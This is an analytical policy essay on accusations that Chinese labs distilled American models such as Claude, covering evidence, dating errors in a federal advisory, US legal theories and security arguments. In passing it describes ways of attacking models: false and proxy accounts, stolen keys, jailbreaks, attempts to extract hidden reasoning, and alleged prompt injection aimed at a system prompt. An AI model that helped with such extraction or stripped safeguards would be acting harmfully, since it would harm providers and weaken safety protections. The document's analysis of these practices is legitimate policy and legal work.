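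Anthropic has much to gain from the accusations. It supports export controls on advanced chips, and argued in its February post that distillation makes Chinese progress look like evidence that the controls don't work. Latent Space noted that the post came out while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for stricter controls, and shortly before DeepSeek released its V4 model. Many replies to the post accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, on the grounds that AI companies had trained their own models on other people's writing from the internet. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the Alibaba allegations had given new momentum to proposals for tighter controls.

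The same article connected the dispute to Anthropic's planned public share sale, where the company's interests are less clear. Investors might welcome government protection from Chinese competitors, but they might also wonder how long Anthropic can stay ahead if Claude is so easy to copy. Anthropic would also take a considerable risk by inventing charges against Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York. Its interests are a better reason to doubt its interpretation of the campaigns than to doubt that they took place. They especially justify caution about its claim that Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, which needs evidence from inside those labs.

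### The federal advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory, which WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists as AA26-251A. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' AI development and say the Chinese government likely knew.

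These claims go beyond Anthropic's. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of the companies' work, it matters much more than if it is one useful source of data. But their only support for this is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort but tell us little about how much the companies gained. The agencies also don't explain why they think the government knew about the campaigns. Even if it did, that wouldn't mean it ordered them.

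The agencies' own figure for scale, given in "billions" and "millions", is surprisingly low. Anthropic's September totals come to about 190 million exchanges with Claude alone, and Lambert estimates that the February campaigns had already produced well over 100 billion tokens. The agencies may have been deliberately cautious, or may just have worded the figure loosely.

The section on DeepSeek contains a more serious problem. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, but most of the 12 models came out later:

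- Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July.
- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model.

Of the models listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before R1. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini". OpenAI has no model with exactly that name, but the entry might refer to GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

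The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. GPT-5 could have contributed to V3.1, though it came out only shortly before, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to V3.2. Part of the claim about V3 could therefore be true. The claim about R1 still wouldn't fit, because R1's last update came before Grok 4, GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were released. Sonnet 4.5 also doesn't fit the dates the agencies gave, because it came out well after mid-2025.

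The agencies also say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model in late 2025. But MiniMax released M2 in October and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can only be true of a later version such as M2.1. In Moonshot's entry, they list Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana as separate models, although both are names for the same Google image model. The agencies may have copied model names from their source material without checking them.

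The advisory is marked version 1.0, and the agencies don't seem to have corrected it by early December. The errors don't show that DeepSeek is innocent, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have accused it on other grounds. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish. But outsiders can judge the advisory only by what it contains, and it is unreliable about which American model was used to train which Chinese one. It adds very little to the original accusation about R1.

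### Did Moonshot distil Fable 5 for Kimi K3?

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, compared it to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in September, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. Lambert doubts that the timing fits the accusation.

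Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 appeared, but it was unavailable for about half of that time. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* notes that the US government restricted it on 12 June, two days after the date of the Alibaba letter. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions, and restored access the next day. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5 for about three days in June and fifteen in July.

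That is far too little time for Fable 5 to have shaped most of K3's training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot had almost certainly finished most of its pre-training before Fable 5 came out. Supervised fine-tuning comes later and takes much less time, so Moonshot could have collected some of Fable 5's answers and trained K3 on them shortly before releasing it. Lambert's doubt is a good objection to the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out a small, late contribution.

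In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story", probably with much of it from Fable, but nothing close to the whole story. He also gives weight to K3's size, since larger models generally perform better. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot covers May to July, the months in question, but the Claude model it names is Opus. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, and the vast majority went to Opus. The public evidence is therefore much better for Opus than for Fable, though Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Claude's answers, including a smaller number from Fable.

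### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment in February, nor did Alibaba when Reuters asked about the June letter. Silence is weak evidence either way, because a company might avoid comment for legal or political reasons even if the accusation were false.

After the accusations about Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported on 27 July. At least one American company, Thinking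 Machines Lab, has done so, but it had Moonshot's permission to train on Kimi K2.5, so the comparison doesn't answer the charge of using false accounts.

Chinese officials were less categorical in private. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The official said they were open to acting in cases of intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

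Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of China's leading AI labs in 2026, including the three that Anthropic accused in February. Xu doesn't dispute that they distilled Claude. He says distillation is a shortcut for independent labs that lack good data and can't buy it from a developed data industry like America's. Labs inside large technology companies have data from their parent companies' other businesses, so Xu expected them to depend on distillation much less. He pointed out that Anthropic hadn't caught any of them, but within months it had accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi. If Anthropic's attribution is correct, a lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because one of these large companies ran the largest campaign.

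### What Chinese documents show

In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Outsiders can read many of these, but not Anthropic's logs.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with GPT-4o mini. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should work together on programming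 problems, then training a smaller model on the plans.

An earlier Reuters review, in July, covered more than 80 papers and patents, including material compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military trained small, specialised models on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They wanted models that could run locally, without the computing power a frontier model needs.

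These documents confirm that some Chinese developers train on American models' answers. Alibaba, one of the companies that Anthropic accuses, openly acknowledges the practice in its paper. The documents don't confirm the covert campaigns, because the researchers published their methods and the Shanghai Jiao Tong dataset has about 10,000 examples, while Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The government documents are also limited evidence of state direction. They encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through Chinese industry, and a policy package that eight agencies issued in January supports it for manufacturing, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

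## Contract, copyright, trade secrets and computer fraud law

By early December 2026, no AI company appears to have sued a developer for unauthorised distillation, and no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with it. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that AI companies had suspended accounts for breaching their terms but had never gone to court to enforce them. Anthropic announced no lawsuit when it accused three Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation in February 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases about other kinds of copying, such as the scraping of song lyrics and insurance quotes, and they disagree about how well those cases apply.

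### Contract

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. The AI company has to show that the developer agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss.

American courts generally enforce online terms if the website gives reasonable notice of them. Anthropic easily meets that standard, because Claude's users must accept the terms to create an account. A company that opens an account in its own name has therefore agreed not to train a rival model on the answers. But Anthropic says most of the Chinese companies it has accused of doing so used proxy services, so the contract is in the name of a reseller or a fictitious person. Anthropic would have to persuade a court that the reseller acted for the company, or that the company accepted the terms by knowingly using Claude. It would have an easier case against DeepSeek, because it says it traced accounts to particular researchers there.

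A company that buys transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did, is harder to hold liable. Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Anthropic could sue the seller, or accuse the buyer of inducing the seller's breach. But AI companies generally let customers share chatbot answers, so the seller may not have breached its contract.

Loss is also hard to show. A distiller who pays for every exchange brings the developer revenue, so the real loss would be sales lost to the rival model. To put a figure on it, Anthropic, for example, would need to show how many customers left for one of Alibaba's Qwen models and how much of that model's appeal came from Claude's answers. Courts have been sceptical of similar claims. In autumn 2026, X Corp., which runs the social network X, asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western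 states, to revive its case against two nonprofits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech. One judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

Winning in an American court would not guarantee payment, because the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have recognised some American money judgments since 2017, but an order to delete a model would be much harder to enforce there. Alibaba has investors and customers in the United States, so it would risk more by ignoring an American court than DeepSeek would.

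A court might also refuse to enforce the ban on competing models because it restricts competition. A company can usually choose its customers, but Henderson and Lemley point out that courts are more suspicious when it makes them promise not to compete. In 2024, a federal judge allowed a case to proceed against LinkedIn for allegedly giving better API access to companies that made such a promise.

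### When copyright law overrides a contract

Copyright law can defeat a contract claim even if the AI company holds no copyright in the answers. Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal law overrides, or "pre-empts", state law where the two conflict. The Copyright Act expressly pre-empts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Congress left some material, such as facts, free for everyone to copy, and pre-emption stops companies from using their terms of service to restrict that copying.

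Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a claim for breach of contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database of telephone listings. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who make it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, said Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, but the Second Circuit still held that copyright law overrode its contract claim, because the claim was an attempt to control copying.

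The Genius case differs from distillation in an important way, though Henderson and Lemley call it "almost exactly the same scenario". Google displayed the lyrics themselves, whereas a distiller trains on Claude's answers without publishing them, and the terms let customers copy those answers for most other purposes. A ban on one use looks less like copyright than a ban on copying does. Henderson and Lemley make a similar argument for terms that forbid harmful uses, such as impersonating real people. They also say that a contract is less likely to be pre-empted if it includes a promise to pay, which API customers make.

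OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a decision from a court there is especially relevant. In May 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed X's claims against a company that copied public posts and sold them. Judge William Alsup concluded that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, which is a broader test than whether X's rights were equivalent to copyright. Users had given X a licence to share their posts, but no right to exclude others from them. X's terms would also have stopped people from making fair use of the posts, which is limited copying that copyright law allows without permission. And they would have given X control of material that Congress left free, such as user names.

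Law professor Guy Rub praised the ruling in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog. He called it one of very few rulings to use this reasoning, which let the judge avoid the many Ninth Circuit decisions that had upheld contracts under the narrower test. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling.

A distiller who used false accounts would get less help from the ruling than Bright Data did. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in a later order, X's posts were public, so Bright Data had no need to invent accounts or misrepresent itself. Claude's answers, by contrast, go only to the account holder. Alsup also distinguished X's "massive regime of adhesive terms", which users had to take or leave, from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate. An ordinary API customer is much like X's users,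 but a large company that negotiated its own agreement is not.

Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less likely to enforce bans on competition than any other term that AI companies impose, though they accept that some courts might. Their prediction is most convincing for a customer who obtained an account honestly and paid the bill.

### Copyright and patents

To sue for copyright infringement, a company must own a copyright in what the defendant copied. American copyright law requires a human author. In 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist", with the machine deciding how to carry them out, and said it won't register the result if a person supplies only a prompt. A user who substantially edits or arranges the text might have a claim to those changes, but Anthropic and OpenAI would not.

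AI companies' own terms also undermine a copyright claim, because they assign any rights in the output to the customer. Anthropic's consumer terms, as Henderson and Lemley quoted them in 2024, assigned those rights only to users who complied with the rest of the terms, so a distiller who breached them may never receive any rights Anthropic had. This makes little practical difference if Anthropic had none, because a breach of the terms would not create a copyright.

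An AI company also can't easily rely on copyright in the model itself. The model's code may well qualify for copyright, but a distiller never sees it. An automated process produces the weights, so they may have no human author, and the distiller doesn't copy them anyway.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) separately prohibits breaking technical protections on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office took the view in 2024 that jailbreaking a model, or getting round its guardrails, doesn't count as breaking such protections. An AI company would also first have to identify a copyrighted work that its controls protect. If it pointed to books or articles stored inside the model, it would be helping the authors and publishers who are suing it. It could also face the obstacle Google met when it sued SerpApi for scraping search results. A California judge dismissed the complaint because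 Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system operated with the copyright owners' authority, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*.

Patent law fits no better, because training on answers doesn't in itself use a patented method. Sokhansanj notes that the leading AI companies have not claimed that it does.

### Trade secrets

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. To be liable, a defendant must have acquired, disclosed or used the secret wrongfully, for example by theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. The Act says that reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, is not an improper means.

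Ordinary answers are a poor candidate for a trade secret, because anyone with an account can get them. The model's general abilities are valuable, but the company sells access to them and advertises them with benchmark scores. The company would therefore have to argue that the secret is the model's detailed learned behaviour, and that a distiller extracts it by collecting a very large number of answers.

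Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft*, an essay for software developers, argues that the reverse engineering defense protects someone who owns a product outright, such as a buyer who takes a machine apart. An API customer has only conditional access, and courts have enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering, as the Federal Circuit did in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). The essay concludes that a customer who knowingly breaks a ban on distillation loses the defense, and that using false accounts makes the acquisition improper.

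The part about false accounts is persuasive, since the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means. The part about the ban is weaker, because the Act refers to breaching a duty of secrecy and the terms don't require customers to keep answers secret. Posting Claude's answers on a forum doesn't betray a confidence, and it is hard to see why training on them would. Henderson and Lemley add that if standard terms could turn lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation, the claim would again face pre-emption. Legal Layer acknowledges that no court has tested its theory.

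The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, from the Eleventh Circuit. Compulife ran a public website that gave life insurance quotes, and a competitor's bots collected tens of millions of them, enough to rebuild much of the database behind the site. The court held that taking so many quotes by automated means could be misappropriation, even though each one was free to anyone. A lower court later found the competitor liable for the scraping, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed that in 2024. The case helps Anthropic because it shows that a trade secret claim can succeed even when each answer is publicly available. But each quote was a piece of the secret database, so a competitor with enough quotes had the database itself. A distiller with 151 million answers doesn't have Claude's weights, only a large sample of Claude's behaviour, from which its own model may learn a little or a lot.

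The trade secret claim is much stronger for hidden reasoning. AI companies withhold it because it would help competitors, and an ordinary customer can't get it by asking. Sokhansanj, who otherwise doubts the trade secret theory, accepts that hidden reasoning would change the case. One lab tried 12,000 extraction methods and most failed, which also suggests that the reasoning was not "readily ascertainable". The lab could reply that a secret was badly protected if typed requests could extract it. It could also argue that each trace was created only in response to the lab's prompt, so it was not a secret that Anthropic already held. A court would probably have to decide whether the traces, taken together, reveal something about how Anthropic trained the model.

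In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a rival, Pathway Medical, in a case that came close to producing a ruling on jailbreaking. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, inputs designed to override a model's instructions. It alleged that Pathway was trying to obtain the system prompt, the hidden text OpenEvidence had written to direct its model. OpenEvidence brought claims under trade secret law, computer fraud law, the DMCA and contract law.

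OpenEvidence dropped that case in October 2025, after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in its separate case against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled a third case, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Neither the dropped case nor the settled one produced a ruling on whether jailbreaking is an improper way to learn a secret. Even a victory would have had limited relevance to training on a chatbot's answers, because a system prompt, which people wrote and kept private, resembles a traditional trade secret more closely than a set of answers does.

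Unlike contract law, trade secret law can apply to someone who buys transcripts. A buyer is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the seller had obtained a trade secret improperly. This could matter for SenseTime, but only if the transcripts contained a trade secret. Legal Layer warns developers who build on an open-weight model that they may inherit liability for how its makers trained it. The warning is reasonable in principle, but Legal Layer concedes that proving such knowledge would be very difficult once someone has cleaned, mixed and repackaged the data.

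### Is it theft?

"Theft" is accurate for stolen payment cards and API keys. It is arguable for hidden reasoning, because the Economic Espionage Act makes stealing trade secrets a federal crime. It is misleading for ordinary answers, which the provider sends to the customer and which probably belong to nobody. Breaching the terms of service doesn't make using those answers theft, just as subletting a flat against the terms of the lease is a breach of contract and not theft of the flat.

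Sokhansanj worries that if lawmakers define distillation as trade secret theft to punish Chinese companies, private companies will use the same definition against American competitors. AI companies would then have something close to a property right in text that copyright law does not protect.

### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, and investigating thousands of false accounts would easily cost more than that.

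In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not those who use permitted access for a bad purpose. The ruling rejected the view, long held by many courts, that breaking a website's rules could "exceed" authorised access. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work, and the Court found that he hadn't violated the Act. By the same reasoning, a developer that honestly opens an account and trains a rival model on the answers has broken a contract but not the CFAA.

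Evading a ban is more likely to violate the CFAA than breaching terms of use alone. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the Act when it kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, and got round a block on its IP addresses. The court said that breaking terms of use would not have been enough on its own. Anthropic says it bans accounts when it detects distillation, and a lab that then returns under new names knows that it no longer has permission. Anthropic would need attribution evidence to prove that the same lab was behind both sets of accounts. A formal letter to each company would also help, by removing any doubt that the company knew it had lost permission.

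A computer fraud case is stronger still if the lab used stolen credentials. In *United States v. Cuomo*, the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a state website to extract protected records, although anyone could visit the site. Using a stolen API key looks very similar. A prosecutor would still have to show that the lab knew the keys were stolen, since the proxy services may have stolen them without telling their customers.

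Using a false name without an earlier ban is an intermediate case. Anyone in a permitted country can open a Claude account, so a false name may not get the user past any real barrier. But Anthropic blocks access from China, and a false American identity gets around that block. Jailbreaking is also uncertain. Henderson and Lemley, writing about requests that a model should have refused, think it is "a stretch" to call it hacking when a user finds words that get the model to answer. Hidden reasoning is closer to the closed area that the Supreme Court described, because the provider withholds it from every customer.

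A recent decision complicates the use of the CFAA against intermediaries. Perplexity, an AI company, makes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to label the agent's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon won an injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it in August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to have "accessed" Amazon's computers.

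Proxy services also act on their customers' instructions, so the same logic could shift responsibility from them to the labs that send the prompts. But Perplexity's users were shopping through their own Amazon accounts, whereas a proxy service uses accounts it created or bought, so a court could easily treat it differently.

### Why nobody has sued

The CFAA seems to give Anthropic a good claim against at least some of the companies it has named, but Anthropic has not sued. Cost is unlikely to be the reason. A more plausible reason is that collecting from Chinese defendants would be difficult, though this applies less to Alibaba.

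Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies may be reluctant to sue over their terms of service because they benefit when courts refuse to enforce such terms. The companies collect text from websites whose terms may forbid it. If Anthropic won a contract case against a rival that trained on Claude's answers, website owners would cite the decision against Anthropic, which is already defending a case brought by Reddit over scraped posts. If Anthropic lost, it would have shown that its own terms are worthless. A Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim limited to the rival's use of false accounts would carry less of this risk.

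AI companies do go to court over more traditional secrets. Musk's xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching employees and encouraging them to take source code. A judge dismissed the case for a second time in June 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The dismissal has little bearing on distillation, because xAI lost for not showing enough wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

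So far, Anthropic has taken its complaints about distillation to the public and to Congress, not to court. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report for China's state-run Global Times, nevertheless quotes an expert, Tian Feng, who said Anthropic was "using litigation to build barriers". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation three months later.

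### China and Europe

Chinese law is less permissive than the official defence of distillation might suggest. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses from using fraud or evading technical controls to obtain or use another business's lawfully held data, if this harms that business and disrupts competition. That describes false accounts and the extraction of hidden reasoning fairly well. It is much less clear that a Chinese court would apply the law against one of the country's most prominent companies to protect Anthropic, which refuses to sell Claude in China.

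European law also treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a secret but, according to Legal Layer, lets a contract forbid it. EU copyright rules allow commercial text and data mining, which includes collecting works to train a model, unless the rights holder has opted out in a form that software can read. This permission covers only works the developer can access lawfully, so it wouldn't protect someone who used fraudulent credentials.

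### The fairness objection

Anthropic's February post drew a charge of hypocrisy that Henderson and Lemley had already made in 2024 against AI companies in general. These companies call it fair use to train on the public's data but forbid others to train on their models' answers. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors over books it had downloaded in bulk from pirate libraries. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 works, at about $3,000 each.

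Anthropic can reply that a court has approved the training itself. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the case that led to the settlement, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use, but he didn't excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Alsup had ruled against X in the Bright Data case a year earlier, and in both cases he was reluctant to let someone control what others learn from material they had obtained properly. *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) also went in the AI company's favour, although the judge in that case stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments.

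That principle helps Anthropic against the authors but weakens its case against a distiller who opened an account honestly. Anthropic can still object to false accounts and stolen keys, because those concern how the distiller got the answers. But Anthropic also got some of its books improperly and had to pay for it, so consistency would require distillers who used fraud to pay as well.

Another reply is that a distiller builds a direct competitor, whereas a chatbot does a different job from a novel. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) gives this some support. Ross had used material from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival research tool, and the judge held that this was not fair use. The case was on appeal in July 2026. But AI companies' chatbots also compete with some of the people whose work trained them, such as journalists and the writers of reference books, which weakens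 the distinction. Those writers also had copyrights in their work, while AI companies have none in their models' answers.

The objection is a good reason to be wary of giving AI companies new rights over their outputs. Sokhansanj argues that the industry would become even more concentrated if these companies could learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them. But the objection doesn't justify dismissing a warning about security, because Anthropic's past piracy of books would not make a hospital's patients any safer if a distilled model helped someone attack its computers.

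### Legal wrong and security risk

The legal status of the practice doesn't settle how dangerous it is. The legal claims depend mostly on how a developer obtained the answers, while the danger depends on what the resulting model can do and who uses it. Critics sometimes argue that the practice can't be a threat because it is only a breach of contract, and AI companies and officials sometimes make it sound like a threat by calling it theft.

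Whether training on a chatbot's answers breaches a contract does not determine how dangerous it is. A student who trains a small chatbot on Claude's answers may break Anthropic's rules without endangering anyone. A hostile army could pose a danger by distilling a powerful open-weight model, even if a permissive licence means it breaks no American contract. A court ruling that Anthropic's ban on competing models is unenforceable would not change what Alibaba's models can do.

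The law still matters to a security assessment in two ways. Fraud and concealment are evidence that a company knew it was unwelcome, though it may have hidden for purely commercial reasons. The law also determines what a government can do without new legislation. Sokhansanj would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to false accounts but not to training on the answers. That would address the fraud, but not a capable model trained on transcripts from an honest customer. If such a model were dangerous, the government would need a justification that didn't depend on fraud. It already has one for advanced chips, whose sale to China it restricts even when the sale involves no fraud.

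## What would make it a serious security concern

Breaking Anthropic's terms harms Anthropic. Whether it also harms anyone's security depends on what "security" means, and people in this dispute use the word in several senses.

### Four kinds of harm

Specialists usually divide information security into confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) and availability (the people who need it can use it). Training on a chatbot's ordinary answers breaches none of these. Anthropic sends each answer to whoever asked for it, nobody reads or alters Claude's weights, and Anthropic's February post doesn't mention any slowdown for other customers. Extracting hidden reasoning or stealing an API key does breach confidentiality.

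National security is a state's ability to protect itself, mainly against other states. The NSA, CISA and FBI called their September warning a "Joint Cybersecurity Advisory", but the harm they stress is a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". The NSA's announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, states that better Chinese models improve China's armed forces and its ability to launch cyberattacks. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, which has worked with a Chinese company on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

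Public safety is at risk if a model helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers. That person may have no connection to any government, and it makes little difference whether the model's developer is American or Chinese.

Lost revenue is not in itself a security harm. If it were, a cheaper chatbot that took Anthropic's customers would be a security concern even if its developers had never used Claude. Suppose Alibaba compensated Anthropic in full for every customer lost to Qwen. That would settle Anthropic's complaint about money, but a criminal using Qwen to break into a hospital's computers would be just as dangerous.

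Michael Kratsios's White House memo raises both commercial and security concerns. ASIS International reports that he warns that cheap, comparable products undermine the American market, and that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols". Critics in China think the commercial worry explains the talk of security. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that training a frontier model costs American companies billions of dollars, and that cheap rivals reduce the return on that investment. A commercial motive is a good reason to examine the security claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false. Lost revenue could also weaken national security indirectly, since revenue pays for research and chips, but that argument needs evidence that the losses are large enough to slow American labs down.

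### Tests of seriousness

The seriousness of a security concern depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, and the number of exchanges is little guide to either. The agencies say Alibaba copied customer-service dialogue, among other abilities. Improving a model's customer service does not make it dangerous, but improving its ability to exploit software flaws might.

Distillation may be responsible for only part of that harm. Suppose a model enables attacks that cause $100 million of damage a month, and without Claude's answers its developer would have built an equally capable model four months later. Distillation is then responsible for about $400 million of the damage, however long the attacks continue. The figure would be higher if the early start also helped the developer build its next model sooner.

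Outsiders can't measure this share directly. CNAS explains that they would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. They lack the model, the developer's own data and the collected answers, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't reveal the share either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because those skills are easier to copy or because Chinese labs put more work into them.

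CNAS nevertheless thinks the evidence is strong enough to act on, partly because the campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't benefiting the labs. That is a fair reason to think the labs gain something. But they might mostly be saving the money they would have spent hiring experts to write the same data, which is much less worrying than gaining a new capability.

A harm is also more serious if nobody can undo it. Anthropic can close an account, and a court can award compensation, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. CNAS adds that once one Chinese lab has absorbed an American model's abilities, other labs can distil them from that lab's model. A national lead is easier to recover. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, compares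 the two countries' best models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by that November. CNAS fears that such recoveries will become harder once AI speeds up AI research, because a lab could then use the abilities it had distilled to make further gains of its own.

Finally, the case for government action is weaker if companies can deal with the problem themselves, by closing accounts, checking customers' identities or suing. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the industry's defences "necessary, but insufficient". One practical reason, according to CNAS, is that Anthropic may not see some of the distillation, because customers can also use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share their prompts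 or the answers with the model's developer. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the House bill on model theft would go well beyond commercial remedies, with a public list of offenders and powers to impose sanctions on them. Still, a commercial loss doesn't become a security threat just because companies can't prevent it. The trade in counterfeit handbags, for example, is still a commercial problem even though lawsuits haven't ended it.

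### The arguments, premise by premise

**Proliferation** is the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who might misuse them. Anthropic made the best-known version of this argument in February:

1. The collected answers carry a dangerous capability into the student model.
2. The student's developer would not soon have had that capability anyway.
3. The teacher's safeguards do not come with it.
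4. Someone will misuse the result.

Anthropic says that safeguards are unlikely to survive distillation. It mentions biological weapons and cyberattacks, and says the risk "multiplies" if the developer releases the weights. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that distilled models may lack proper safety measures. Kratsios goes further than Anthropic and suggests that distillers remove safeguards on purpose. The difference matters because a developer that lost safeguards by accident could add its own.

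The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 24% chance. That is low for an argument people often present as obvious, but it would be alarmingly high if the result were a biological attack.

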